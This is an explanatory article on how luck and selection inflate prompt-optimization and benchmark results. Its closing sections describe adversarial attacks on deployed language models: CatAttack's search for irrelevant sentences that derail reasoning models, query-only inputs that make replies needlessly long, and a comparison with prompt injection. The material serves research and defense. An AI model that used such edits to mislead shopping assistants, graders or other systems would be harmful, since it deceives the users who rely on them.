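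In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the comments fall into eight groups by the identity they mention, such as a religion or race. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the sentences come from ten genres of text. In the third benchmark, the model identifies toxic comments in six languages.

The researchers scored each prompt by its worst-group score, which is the lowest balanced accuracy among the groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on toxic comments and the accuracy on harmless ones, so a model that calls everything toxic gets 50%. Developers use the worst-group score when they want a system to work for everyone and not just on average.

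The chance baseline is the average gain over the seed that the best of N prompts would show if none of them were truly better. Marchenko and Somov estimated it with a paired bootstrap. They drew a new test set at random from the real one, with some questions appearing several times and others not at all. They calculated each prompt's gain over the seed on the new set and subtracted its gain on the real set, which left only the effect of the random draw. They then recorded the largest result.

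Suppose three prompts gained 1, −1 and 0 points on the real test set and 3, −0.5 and −1 on the new draw. The differences are 2, 0.5 and −1, so this draw contributes the largest, 2 points. The chance baseline is the average of these contributions over 4,000 draws. Every prompt is scored on the same draw, which preserves the correlations between prompts.

| Benchmark | Prompts in the pool | Best gain | Chance baseline | Gain that luck exceeds 5% of the time | Draws in which luck matched the best gain |
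|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 74% |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.4% |
| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 13% |

On CivilComments, the best prompt gained less than would be expected from chance alone. The prompts did change the model's behaviour, but mostly by reducing one kind of error while increasing the other. On whichever class of comment the model judged less accurately, 31 of the 36 prompts differed significantly from the seed in accuracy, with 14 better and 17 worse. In balanced accuracy over the whole test set, no prompt was significantly better than the seed and five were significantly worse.

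The gain on MultiNLI is too large for luck to be a likely explanation. The chance baseline can help show whether there is a gain, but not how large it is, because it assumes that all the prompts are equally good. A prompt that is clearly better than the rest will often win without being lucky, so its score is less inflated. Subtracting the baseline, which gives 2.4 points here, may therefore understate the true gain.

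### When the worst group changes

The table shows balanced accuracy in each language of the multilingual test. Two prompts significantly improved performance in the language that had started out worst, although the test looks like a failure in the table. GEPA, an optimizer that rewrites a prompt in response to the model's mistakes, produced both prompts.

| Language | Seed | GEPA prompt A | GEPA prompt B |
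|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| Russian | 97.2 | 96.0 | 96.8 |
| Hindi | 81.9 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Arabic | 79.9 | 79.1 | 76.6 |
| German | 77.7 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| Amharic | 72.1 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Lowest of the six | 72.1 | 74.5 | 75.5 |

Prompt A raised the Amharic score by 6.1 points. The German score fell and became the lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. The drop in German was also not significant once the researchers corrected for comparing six languages.

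Which prompt is better depends on the goal. Prompt A improved Amharic results more, while prompt B raised the lowest score more. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting both figures.

A prompt could also raise the Amharic score just by making the model more likely to call comments toxic. With prompt A, the model caught 85% of the toxic Amharic comments instead of 60%, and also wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless ones instead of 16%. But a one-line edit with almost the same rate of false alarms caught only 76% of the toxic comments, so prompt A did more than make the model stricter.

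Worst-group scores are also noisier than averages, because each group contains only part of the test set. On all three benchmarks, the chance baseline was about three times as high for the worst group as for the whole test set. The researchers isolated this effect by dividing the MultiNLI questions into ten random groups. The model's answers did not change, but the number of optimized prompts with a significant gain fell from 17 of 22 to none.

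### Gains that did not transfer

Four optimized prompts significantly improved performance on the group that had started out worst. That group was Amharic comments for two of the prompts and the MultiNLI genre "verbatim" for the other two. Marchenko and Somov gave the same prompts to two other models.

| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA prompt A, Amharic | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
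| GEPA prompt B, Amharic | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE prompt, "verbatim" | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| GEPA prompt, "verbatim" | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over to the other two models, and three of the changes on "verbatim" were significant losses. With the seed prompt, both models were about as accurate as Gemma and largely had trouble with the same groups, so they weren't simply worse at the tasks.

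These losses seem to have occurred because the prompts corrected mistakes that were particular to Gemma. With the seed prompt, for example, Gemma missed 40% of the toxic Amharic comments, so it could improve a lot by flagging more. Flagging more could harm a model that makes different mistakes. The winner's curse doesn't explain the losses, because a prompt that was merely lucky on Gemma should have an effect close to zero on another model, not a significantly negative one. The difference between Gemma and the other model was also significant in all eight comparisons.

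Four prompts and two other models are a small sample, but the result fits what Sclar and colleagues found for formatting, where the better of two templates on one model was only slightly more likely to be better on another. A gain that doesn't transfer can still be real, and it is useful to a developer who will only run the prompt on Gemma. But it is misleading to use that prompt to compare Gemma with other models, or to present the gain as one that any model would get.

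### Searches that reuse their questions

Marchenko and Somov kept the optimizers away from the test questions, so luck could affect only the comparison of the finished prompts. An optimizer makes the same kind of selection repeatedly as it runs. Hu and Tang studied a search in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, tested them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers measured the true effect on 600 questions that the search never used.

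The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the held-out questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

Keeping whatever scores better is especially risky when most changes are harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measured change has a standard error of 5 points, the rewrite will still appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain will average 2.6 points, and the search will keep a harmful change and record it as an improvement.

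The searches had some value. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, at least three quarters of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. A short, vague instruction leaves plenty of room for real improvement. Later rewrites have less to add, but the search keeps selecting prompts that scored well by chance.

The established optimizers GEPA and MIPROv2 have the same problem. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation scores overstated the gain by up to 26 points and MIPROv2's by up to 7.

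The remedy is to score the starting prompt and the final one on held-out questions, so that the winner doesn't benefit from luck on the questions used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that 64 held-out questions were enough to remove the bias on average, but with a test that small, individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. In Taneja's *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search raised accuracy from 40% to 80% on the 5 reasoning questions it used and from 20% to 50% on 10 held-out ones. Those gains are only two and three more right answers, too few to tell how much of the improvement was luck.

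Luck can also make an optimizer look worse than it is. Marchenko and Somov checked whether 12 optimizer runs had discarded better prompts than the ones they returned. The candidate with the best test score in each run beat the returned prompt by 2.1 points on average. When they chose the best candidate on one half of the questions and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, the advantage disappeared (−0.1 points).

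### SIREN

A simple held-out split leaves fewer questions both for choosing a prompt and for scoring it. If a developer has 500 questions and uses half for each, the standard error of the score rises from 1.8 to 2.5 points. A different random split might also select a different prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose SIREN, a method that averages over many splits.

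Their ultimate target is the average accuracy, on new questions, of the prompts that repeated searches with a given budget would return. It is an average because repeating the search with other questions would probably return a different prompt. SIREN estimates something narrower, which is how well the shortlist of prompts from one completed search, combined with a fixed rule for choosing among them, would do on new questions.

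The developer first runs the prompt search on one set of questions and freezes the resulting shortlist. The model then answers a separate pool of questions with each shortlisted prompt, and SIREN splits this pool at random into two halves. SIREN uses the scores on one half to set each prompt's weight, then takes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. It does this for 10 random splits and averages the results.

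The weights come from the softmax formula, the one that turns a model's logits into probabilities. Suppose two prompts score 40% and 30% on the half that sets the weights. With SIREN's usual temperature of 1, their weights are

e^0.40 ÷ (e^0.40 + e^0.30) = 0.525 and 0.475

If the two prompts then score 38% and 31% on the other half, the estimate for this split is 0.525 × 38 + 0.475 × 31 = 34.7%. This is the expected accuracy from picking one of them at random with those probabilities.

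Finally, SIREN calculates a confidence interval. Each question can change the weights when it is in one half and the scores when it is in the other. SIREN calculates each question's combined influence, then multiplies these influences by random numbers 2,000 times to estimate how much the result would vary with other questions. This method avoids repeating the search.

Gradual weights make the interval more reliable than always choosing the top prompt. When two prompts have similar scores, a tiny change can switch which one is chosen, and the interval calculation misses this variation. In a simulation with two prompts, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so as little as 89.8% of the time when the top prompt was always chosen, and at least 93.7% of the time with gradual weights.

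### What SIREN's results measure

The main experiment ran two prompt searches, random search and the optimizer DSPy, on eleven open models at four budgets, using mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The table compares three ways of reporting the result. "Naive" means reporting the best score on the full pool, and "simple split" means choosing the prompt on one half and scoring it on the other. Each cell gives the average difference from a reference value in percentage points. The number in brackets is how many times out of 44 the method correctly indicated whether the search had beaten the default prompt.

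| Questions and search | Naive | Simple split | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 (21) | +1.48 (35) | −0.01 (42) |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 (33) | −0.37 (31) | −0.05 (43) |
| Law, random search | +1.90 (15) | +1.73 (20) | +0.08 (42) |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 (40) | +0.43 (35) | −0.20 (40) |

The comparison in which SIREN appears far more accurate favours it, because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting rule. At a temperature of 1, that rule gives good and bad prompts nearly equal weight, such as 0.525 and 0.475 in the example. The reference is therefore close to the average score of the whole shortlist. For Llama 3.1 on mathematics with the smallest random search, the reference was 14.5%, while the simple split gave 18.8% and the naive method 20.3%. A developer who used the best prompt could expect a score near the simple split's figure, since that figure comes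 from questions not used to choose the prompt.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with the accuracy its own selection rule would achieve on new questions. By this standard, the average error was 0.22 points for the naive method and 0.24 for SIREN, and each was right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. Most of the naive method's apparent bias in the table therefore came from a difference in what the two methods measure, and the winner's curse itself was small in this experiment.

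A simulation in which all prompts are equally good is easier to interpret, because the choice of rule then does not affect the true accuracy. Two systems, A and B, each had a true accuracy of about 59.6% on a test of 500 questions. B always tried 3 prompts, while the number A tried varied.

| Prompts tried by A | Inflation of A's best score | A declared better, by best score | Error of SIREN's estimate |
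|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.5 | 48% | −0.2 |
| 5 | +2.3 | 62% | 0.0 |
| 10 | +3.1 | 76% | +0.1 |
| 20 | +3.7 | 86% | +0.1 |
| 50 | +4.0 | 94% | −0.3 |

When A had 50 prompts and the other system had 3, A almost always appeared to win, although the systems were equally good. SIREN never showed a winner, partly because it required the two confidence intervals not to overlap, a much stricter rule than comparing two scores. More important, its estimates were nearly unbiased. A simple held-out split would also avoid the bias, but its estimates would be less precise.

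### Choosing prompts on a leaderboard

Selecting the highest score on a leaderboard can inflate it even when nobody searches for a prompt. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries. Two entries shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples of tasks, ranked the entries on each, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the tasks secret wouldn't help, because the inflation comes from their limited number.

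Choosing a favourable prompt adds to this. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can find or group texts with similar meanings. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text. MTEB, a widely used benchmark for them, scores each model with one instruction per task, and developers can supply their own instructions.

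The researchers tested 6 open models on 11 tasks, including search, classification and judging how similar two sentences are. For each task, three language models wrote about 40 short instructions, such as "Classify the movie review:". The researchers then recalculated the ranking in two situations. In one, a single developer uses its model's best prompt for each task while the other models keep their default prompts. In the other, one party sets all the prompts and gives the rival models their worst ones. The table shows average ranks over 1,000 random draws of the tasks and prompts.

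| Model | All use default prompts | Own best prompts, rivals' defaults | Own best prompts, rivals' worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| E5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| BGE-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| BGE-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| BGE-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Someone who chooses the prompts for all six models can make any of them rank first, even the weakest, because some of the worst prompts lower scores drastically. When the task was to find arguments about controversial questions, BGE-small scored 0.576 with its default prompt and 0.009 with its worst. No one can do this on a public leaderboard, where developers choose prompts only for their own models. It could happen when a company compares its own product with competitors, or when a paper tunes the prompt for a new method but not for the older ones.

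A developer who controls only its own prompts has much less influence. The three strongest models didn't change rank, and the two smaller BGE models gained about one place. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen report that BGE-large rises from fifth to third, overtaking E5-large, but in their random draws its average rank improves only from 4.1 to 3.9, and E5-large stays ahead at 3.1. The researchers also chose the best prompts using the same scores they used to rank the models, so some of the movement may be luck.

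### Defaults that understate a model

A default prompt can also make a model look worse than it is. MTEB's results for the BGE models use the default prompt, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:", for every task, including those unrelated to search. It works well for search. But when BGE-base had to classify the sentiment of tweets, it scored 41.7% with the default, the lowest of all the prompts tested, and 51.8% with "Label this example:". On a test of judging how similar two news articles are, its score rose from 0.466 with the default to 0.678 with the best prompt.

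The best of about 40 scores will be somewhat inflated by luck here too, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The default prompt scored at or near the bottom of the range, so a developer who picked almost any other prompt without looking at the scores would have done better. The default also describes the wrong task, which is an obvious reason for its low score. Reporting only that score would understate what BGE-base can do with a suitable instruction.

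Most of the models had the opposite pattern, with published scores above the median of the 40 or so prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this to researchers who try many analyses and publish the most favourable one, though they stress that it can happen without intent to mislead. But a high default score could also arise without selection, because a model may work best with the kind of instruction its developers trained it on. Unlike the range of scores across prompts, a test on held-out questions can separate the two explanations, because an advantage from luck would shrink there, while one from training would remain.

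The study covers only English tasks and models with up to 0.6 billion parameters, so larger embedding models may be more or less sensitive. Like Sclar and colleagues, the researchers recommend reporting how much scores vary across prompts.

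## Searching for an edit that changes each answer

Searching for one prompt to use on a whole benchmark usually adds a few points by luck. A stronger form of search edits the prompt separately for each question. The tester compares the model's reply with the answer key and, if the reply is wrong, tries other versions of the prompt until one produces the right answer. Because the tester uses the key to decide when to stop, the score partly reflects the tester's knowledge of the answers.

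Even a model that guesses at random can score well under this rule. With four options, each try fails with probability 3/4, so the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 94%. Adding questions would reduce the effect of luck if the tester chose one prompt for the whole benchmark, but here the tester selects again on every question, so the expected score is 94% on both 100 questions and 10,000.

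### Best, average and worst accuracy

A real model reliably answers many questions correctly, so the search can change fewer of its answers. Suppose it always gets 70% of the questions right and 20% wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 10% right on each try. Its expected accuracy is 75%. If a question counts as right when any of ten variants succeeds, the score is about 80%, because the model fails all ten times on only about one in 1,024 of the uncertain questions. If all ten variants must succeed, the score is about 70%.

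| Model | Average | Best of ten per question | Worst of ten per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among four options | 25% | 94% | 0% |
| 70% always right, 20% always wrong, 10% right half the time | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Every question right 75% of the time | 75% | 100% | 6% |

The edits have no effect in any of these rows, and ten runs of an unedited prompt would give the same figures. The search can therefore make a model look more competent or more fragile than it is. With 100 questions, the model in the second row gets about 75 right in a first run. One researcher could search for edits that correct the 25 wrong answers and report that 5 of them, or 20%, are fixable, while another could search for edits that spoil the 75 right answers and report 5 failures. Both would have found only questions the model was unsure about.

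Running the chosen edit several more times on the same question shows whether it succeeded by luck. If the edit does nothing, it will succeed about half the time, as the original prompt does. But even an edit with a reliable effect can produce a meaningless score. Suppose the four edits are the hints "The answer is A" to "The answer is D", and the model always follows the hint. For every question, one of the four hints will produce the right answer, so the model scores 100% by copying the hints.

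*FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark for financial reasoning, calls the best-per-question score oracle accuracy:

oracle accuracy = questions that at least one version answers correctly ÷ all questions

The paper treats this as an upper bound that no working system could rely on, since choosing the version requires knowing the correct answer. Its counterpart is worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that every version answers correctly. Testers should use these names and state the number of versions, because each additional version can only raise the upper bound and lower worst-case accuracy.

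Both figures are useful when reported with the average. Kelly and colleagues found that models could solve nearly every task at least once, so oracle accuracy alone would have hidden the models' inconsistency.

### Gains from choosing a paraphrase

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of how much models might gain from better wording. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 rewrote the instruction for each of 120 tasks in 26 ways, such as changing a modal verb or the word order. Five open models then answered 200 examples from each task under every version of its instruction. The researchers scored replies from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence a reply shares with the reference answer.

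The researchers' main figure is the "median gain", which was 5.5% for Llama 3 8B, 6.7% for Mixtral 8x7B and 13.4% for Gemma 7B. For each example, they took the median of only the paraphrases that beat the original instruction, so the figure is not the gain from a typical paraphrase.

In one example, Llama 3 8B had to summarise a review of cat food. With the original instruction it wrote "Good Value Cat Food", which scored 0.33. Nine of the 26 paraphrases did better, and those nine had a median score of 0.67 and a best score of 1.00. Two matched the original and 15 scored zero. The average over all the paraphrases was about 0.27, so choosing one at random would have lowered the expected score, although the example counts as a doubling in the median-gain calculation.

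One of the zeros came from a paraphrase type called "identity", which should leave the instruction unchanged. If it did, the difference from the original score was due to chance, which is possible because the models ran at a temperature of 0.2. The rewriting model may instead have changed the instruction by mistake.

Wahle and colleagues describe the median as the gain a user could expect by selecting one of the paraphrases that beat the original, but the user can't tell which ones those are without the reference answer. For the model that is unsure about 10% of the questions, this calculation would give a gain of about 5 points even if the edits did nothing. The median gain is therefore best read as the typical improvement after someone has identified the paraphrases that help.

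Choosing the best paraphrase for every example would raise the gain for Llama 3 8B to 21.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the best prompt is hard to find, but say that using it would put the model well ahead of the 70-billion-parameter version. That comparison uses the smaller model's best result from many prompts but the larger model's result from only one.

The study's averages for whole groups of paraphrases are better evidence that wording can help, because they include the paraphrases that lowered scores. Changes to word forms, including modal verbs, raised the average in 22 of 24 families of tasks. Changes to vocabulary had mixed effects, raising scores by 10.8% on summarization but lowering them by 7.0% on text classification.

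### Whether models can predict their own flips

If a model could tell which edits would change its answer, it could warn users when a reply depended on a detail of the prompt. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used a benchmark of questions about a model's own behaviour to test whether models can tell. A program assigns the benchmark's 17 fixed edits at random to mathematics, programming, social-bias and safety questions. Zeng et al. also searched for edits that flip answers, but only to produce training data.

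To test flip prediction, the researchers run the model on the original and edited prompts and record whether its answer changes. In a separate conversation, they show it both prompts and ask whether its answer would differ. In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, for a total of 623 pounds. The edit adds a note that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset is 497 pounds, one less than the correct 498.

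| Model | Runs that changed to 622 | Prediction | Correct by majority of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 | No change | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 | No change | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | No change | Yes |

All three models predicted that they would ignore the note, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually noticed the contradiction and then followed the note. Their changed answers aren't clearly errors, since a reader could also take the note as a correction. Many of the other edits also change the prompt's meaning. One asks for a smaller number than the calculation gives, and another tells the model to include a print statement in its program. The benchmark therefore measures whether models can predict their own behaviour rather than whether they are robust.

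A high share of correct predictions can be misleading. If a model's answers flip on only 5% of the questions, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the particular example:

skill = score − score of the simple rule

For yes-or-no questions, the simple rule always gives the more common answer. Averaged over nine kinds of task, the best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a skill of 0.147, and Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly below zero. These low averages still overstate how well models predict flips, because much of the total comes from two other tasks, in which the model predicts its full output or writes an edit that would change its answer. The simple rule scores zero on both, so any success counts in full as skill.

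Chance also limits what a model can predict. The main comparison ran each prompt only once, and the services for OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models required a temperature of 1. In one programming example, Claude Opus 4.7 used a loop in two of five runs before an edit and in all five after it. If those rates are typical, running each prompt once would show a change about 60% of the time, and no model could predict whether a particular pair of runs would show one.

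### How the search shapes the examples

For the training data, Claude Opus 4.5 proposed edits to questions from roughly 100 other datasets. It was instructed to propose edits that look harmless but change the answer, edits that look important but don't change it, and borderline cases. The model under study then answered the original and edited questions. When an edit didn't have the intended effect, the program sent the result back to Claude, which tried again.

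The search was necessary because Claude was poor at guessing which edits would work. For Qwen3-8B, its first proposals flipped too few answers on MMLU and ARC-Challenge and too many on TruthfulQA. Three rounds of feedback removed most of the imbalance. After further balancing, 42.5% of the flip-prediction examples for Llama-3.1-8B had one answer and 57.5% had the other. Because these shares result from the researchers' choices, they don't measure how often ordinary edits change the model's answers.

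Some flips are correct because the edit changed the question. One MMLU problem asks for the identity element of the operation a + b + 1, which is −1. Claude changed the operation to a + b − 1, whose identity element is 1, and Qwen3-8B changed its answer to 1. This flip is a valid example for teaching a model to predict its own answers, but counting it as a failure of robustness would be a mistake.

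After the search, the program ran the original and edited prompts five more times each and labelled each edit from the new results. This keeps a lucky result during the search from deciding the label, but chance can still affect it. The program records a flip when the answers differ in at least three of the five pairs of runs. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, with or without the edit, that will happen in half of cases even though the edit has no effect. Measuring the noise floor, which is how often the program records a flip when the prompt hasn't changed, would reveal the problem.

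Balanced examples are useful for training because a model can't succeed by always predicting no change. But a balanced test would overstate how reliable the model's warnings are if flips are rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a model detects 80% of flips and gives a false warning on 20% of the edits that don't cause one. If half the edits cause flips, 80% of its warnings are right. If only 5 in 100 do, it correctly warns of 4 and gives 19 false warnings, so only 17% are right.

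Training on these examples improved the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on the benchmark's four datasets, none of which the search had used. But the models may have learned general patterns in how language models react to edits rather than how they themselves reach an answer. After training, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Zeng and colleagues suggest searching for edits separately for each model in future tests. They note that this would expose each model's own blind spots but make the scores harder to compare, since every model would face different edits.

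### Voting without the answer key

Majority voting doesn't use the answer key, so a user could obtain the same score. Testers should call this score majority-vote accuracy and state the number of votes. For the model that is unsure about 10% of the questions, voting leaves the expected accuracy at 75% if, on each of those questions, the model is equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer. Searching with the key raises it to 80%.

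*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared the two approaches on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, using 64 replies per question from each of two small models. The search with the answer key chose only how many replies, from 1 to 64, would vote on each question.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one reply | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote among 64 replies | 36.9% | 31.3% |
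| Accuracy with the number of votes chosen by the key | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| Questions on which 64 votes did worse than one reply | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Voting raised average accuracy slightly but lowered it on most questions, because it makes the model's most common answer even more common. With two possible answers, a majority vote of five raises accuracy to 68% if the model is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to 32% if the model is right 40% of the time. Many of the losses were probably small, because accuracy can't fall far on a question the model almost never gets right.

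Bahuguna calls the score chosen with the key "an upper bound, not a method". Part of that score was luck, since accuracy fell by 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama when he chose the number of votes, up to 32, on half of the replies and scored the choice on the other half. He also tried two rules that don't need the key. One stopped early when the first replies agreed, and the other when the model's token probabilities showed little uncertainty. Neither changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared with always using 64 votes, so almost all of the remaining advantage over voting came from using the key.

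### Searching with a checker

An evaluation can legitimately retry a question until the answer is right if users will also have a way to check answers. For example, a program can verify a formal mathematical proof without knowing a correct proof in advance, so a system can keep generating proofs until one passes. The success rate within a stated number of checked attempts describes something the system can do in use, although it isn't the accuracy of a single reply.

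Comparisons still need equal budgets. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) compared LEGO-Prover, which builds a library of intermediate results while it writes proofs for the checker Isabelle, with a simpler method that repeatedly prompts the model for a proof. On a fifth of a standard test set, with GPT-4o and 50 attempts each, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of the problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%.

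However, each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. With the same computing budget as the simpler method, LEGO-Prover could make only 9 attempts and solved 23.8%, which differed from the simpler method's result by well within the variation between runs. Its apparent advantage came from a larger search. Matching the number of attempts therefore doesn't make two success rates comparable when the attempts use different amounts of computation.

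The checker also has to be reliable. If it accepts 1% of bad solutions, a system that produces 100 bad solutions has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This matters more for programs that only have to pass a few tests than for formal proofs, where the checker examines every step.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, want to know the most a model could do for a determined user. Average accuracy with one prompt can understate this, because the model may refuse or misunderstand a task it could perform. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.7 answered a journalist's question about substances that bodybuilders abuse in all five runs, but refused in one of five when the prompt also specified an output format. Searching for a prompt that avoids such refusals gives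 a better estimate of what the model can do.

Allowing many attempts can be appropriate here too. A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The higher figure is relevant to the danger if the task is to break into a test computer, because the user can see which attempt worked. But a user with 100 conflicting answers to a factual question may have no way to pick out the right one.

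An evaluator who uses the answer key to choose the best of ten replies to each multiple-choice question would give even a guessing model a score of 94%, making it look dangerous. For knowledge tests, the evaluator should search for a prompt on practice questions and then score it on held-out ones. The evaluator should report the result as the highest performance found and give the number of prompts and attempts. Unlike oracle accuracy, this result is a lower bound on what the model can do, apart from sampling error, because a longer search or a more skilled user might find a better prompt.

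## Using small edits to mislead deployed systems

Someone who benefits from a wrong answer, whom researchers call an attacker, may deliberately edit the input to cause it. A seller might want a shopping assistant to recommend an inferior product, or a student might want an AI grader to accept a bad essay. An attacker needs only one edit to succeed, so accuracy under random typos is a poor guide to how well a system will cope with an attacker.

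### What the attacker controls

A person who types the whole prompt can usually mislead only themselves, though they can still waste the provider's computing power. The danger is greater when a system reads text from one party to answer another. For example, sellers write the product descriptions that a shopping assistant compares. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also mentions shared code and intermediary services that pass prompts between users and AI companies.

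The attacker also needs a way to find an edit that works. With an open model, they can use its weights to calculate which changes would affect the output most, but with a commercial model they can usually only send prompts and read the replies. Miao and colleagues compared both kinds of access for inputs designed to make replies needlessly long. The largest increase was 31.5-fold with full access to the model and 18.5-fold with queries alone. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore limit such attacks without preventing them.

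An attacker who can't query the target, or finds it too expensive, can search for an edit on another model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the target. If the search succeeds on 35% of inputs and 20% of those edits transfer, the attacker will mislead the target on 7% of inputs. An edit that works on many inputs is more dangerous, because other people can reuse it without searching.

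These edits differ from prompt injection, a better-known attack that hides instructions in the text a system reads. A hidden instruction might tell an assistant to recommend a certain product, and it works if the assistant obeys text it should only read. A synonym or an irrelevant sentence contains no command, so the system fails by misreading its input. Training a system to obey only its user may therefore stop hidden instructions without helping it ignore irrelevant text.

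### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for irrelevant sentences that would make models fail on any mathematics problem. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Querying R1 thousands of times would have been slow and expensive, so their search method, CatAttack, tested candidate sentences on DeepSeek V3, a weaker model from the same company. GPT-4o proposed text to add before or after each problem, and another model checked V3's answer against the key. If the answer was still right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times.

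| Stage of the search | Problems |
|---|---|
| Problems sampled | 2,000 |
| V3 answered correctly without added text | 1,618 |
| V3 answered wrongly with some added text | 574 |
| R1 also answered wrongly with that text | 114 |
| The added text had not changed the meaning | about 68 |
| R1's answer also differed from a human solution | about 55 |

In a human check, the added text had changed the meaning of the problem in 40% of cases, and R1's answer was correct in about a fifth of the rest. The last two rows apply these percentages to all 114 problems, which lowers the share of edits that transferred to R1 from the reported 20% to about 10%.

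Chance may explain some of these failures too. If V3 has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each attempt, 20 attempts at a problem will produce at least one wrong answer 33% of the time, close to the 35% CatAttack achieved. In that case, the search mainly found problems that V3 answers inconsistently, and many of those would be hard for R1 as well.

A test on other problems gives better evidence. Rajeev and colleagues selected three additions that didn't depend on the problem: advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a particular number as the answer. They added each to 225 problems and ran every version several times on R1 and on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's replies. The table shows how many times higher the error rate was with each addition than without one. It assumes that the paper numbers the three additions in the same order throughout.

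| Addition | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving money | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested number | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| An error with any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The last row is the study's headline result. R1's error rate was 1.5% without an addition and 4.5% when an error with any of the three additions was counted. But three attempts give a model more chances to fail than one, even if the additions have no effect. With an error rate of 1.5%, at least one of three independent attempts will fail 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The smaller model's normal error rate works out at 2.8%, so the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the researchers measured 8.0%.

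The baseline appears to be the error rate of a single reply. If so, chance could account for almost all of the tripling. If errors cluster on the same few problems, chance would account for less of the increase, and the additions could account for more.

The results for single additions avoid this problem but show smaller effects. The suggested number raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 3.0%, which is about three more errors on 225 problems. According to the abstract, the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the table it has no effect on R1 and only a small one on the other model.

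### Why the answers changed

The published examples suggest that models don't always treat the additions as irrelevant. In one, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the cost in 10 months, so the store's monthly revenue must be $4,000. When advice to save at least a fifth of earnings was added, V3 answered $4,625. This would be correct if Kim saved a fifth of the monthly profit, because $4,625 less expenses is $3,125, and 80% of that is the $2,500 needed each month. V3 seems to have taken the advice as part of the problem, which isn't an absurd reading.

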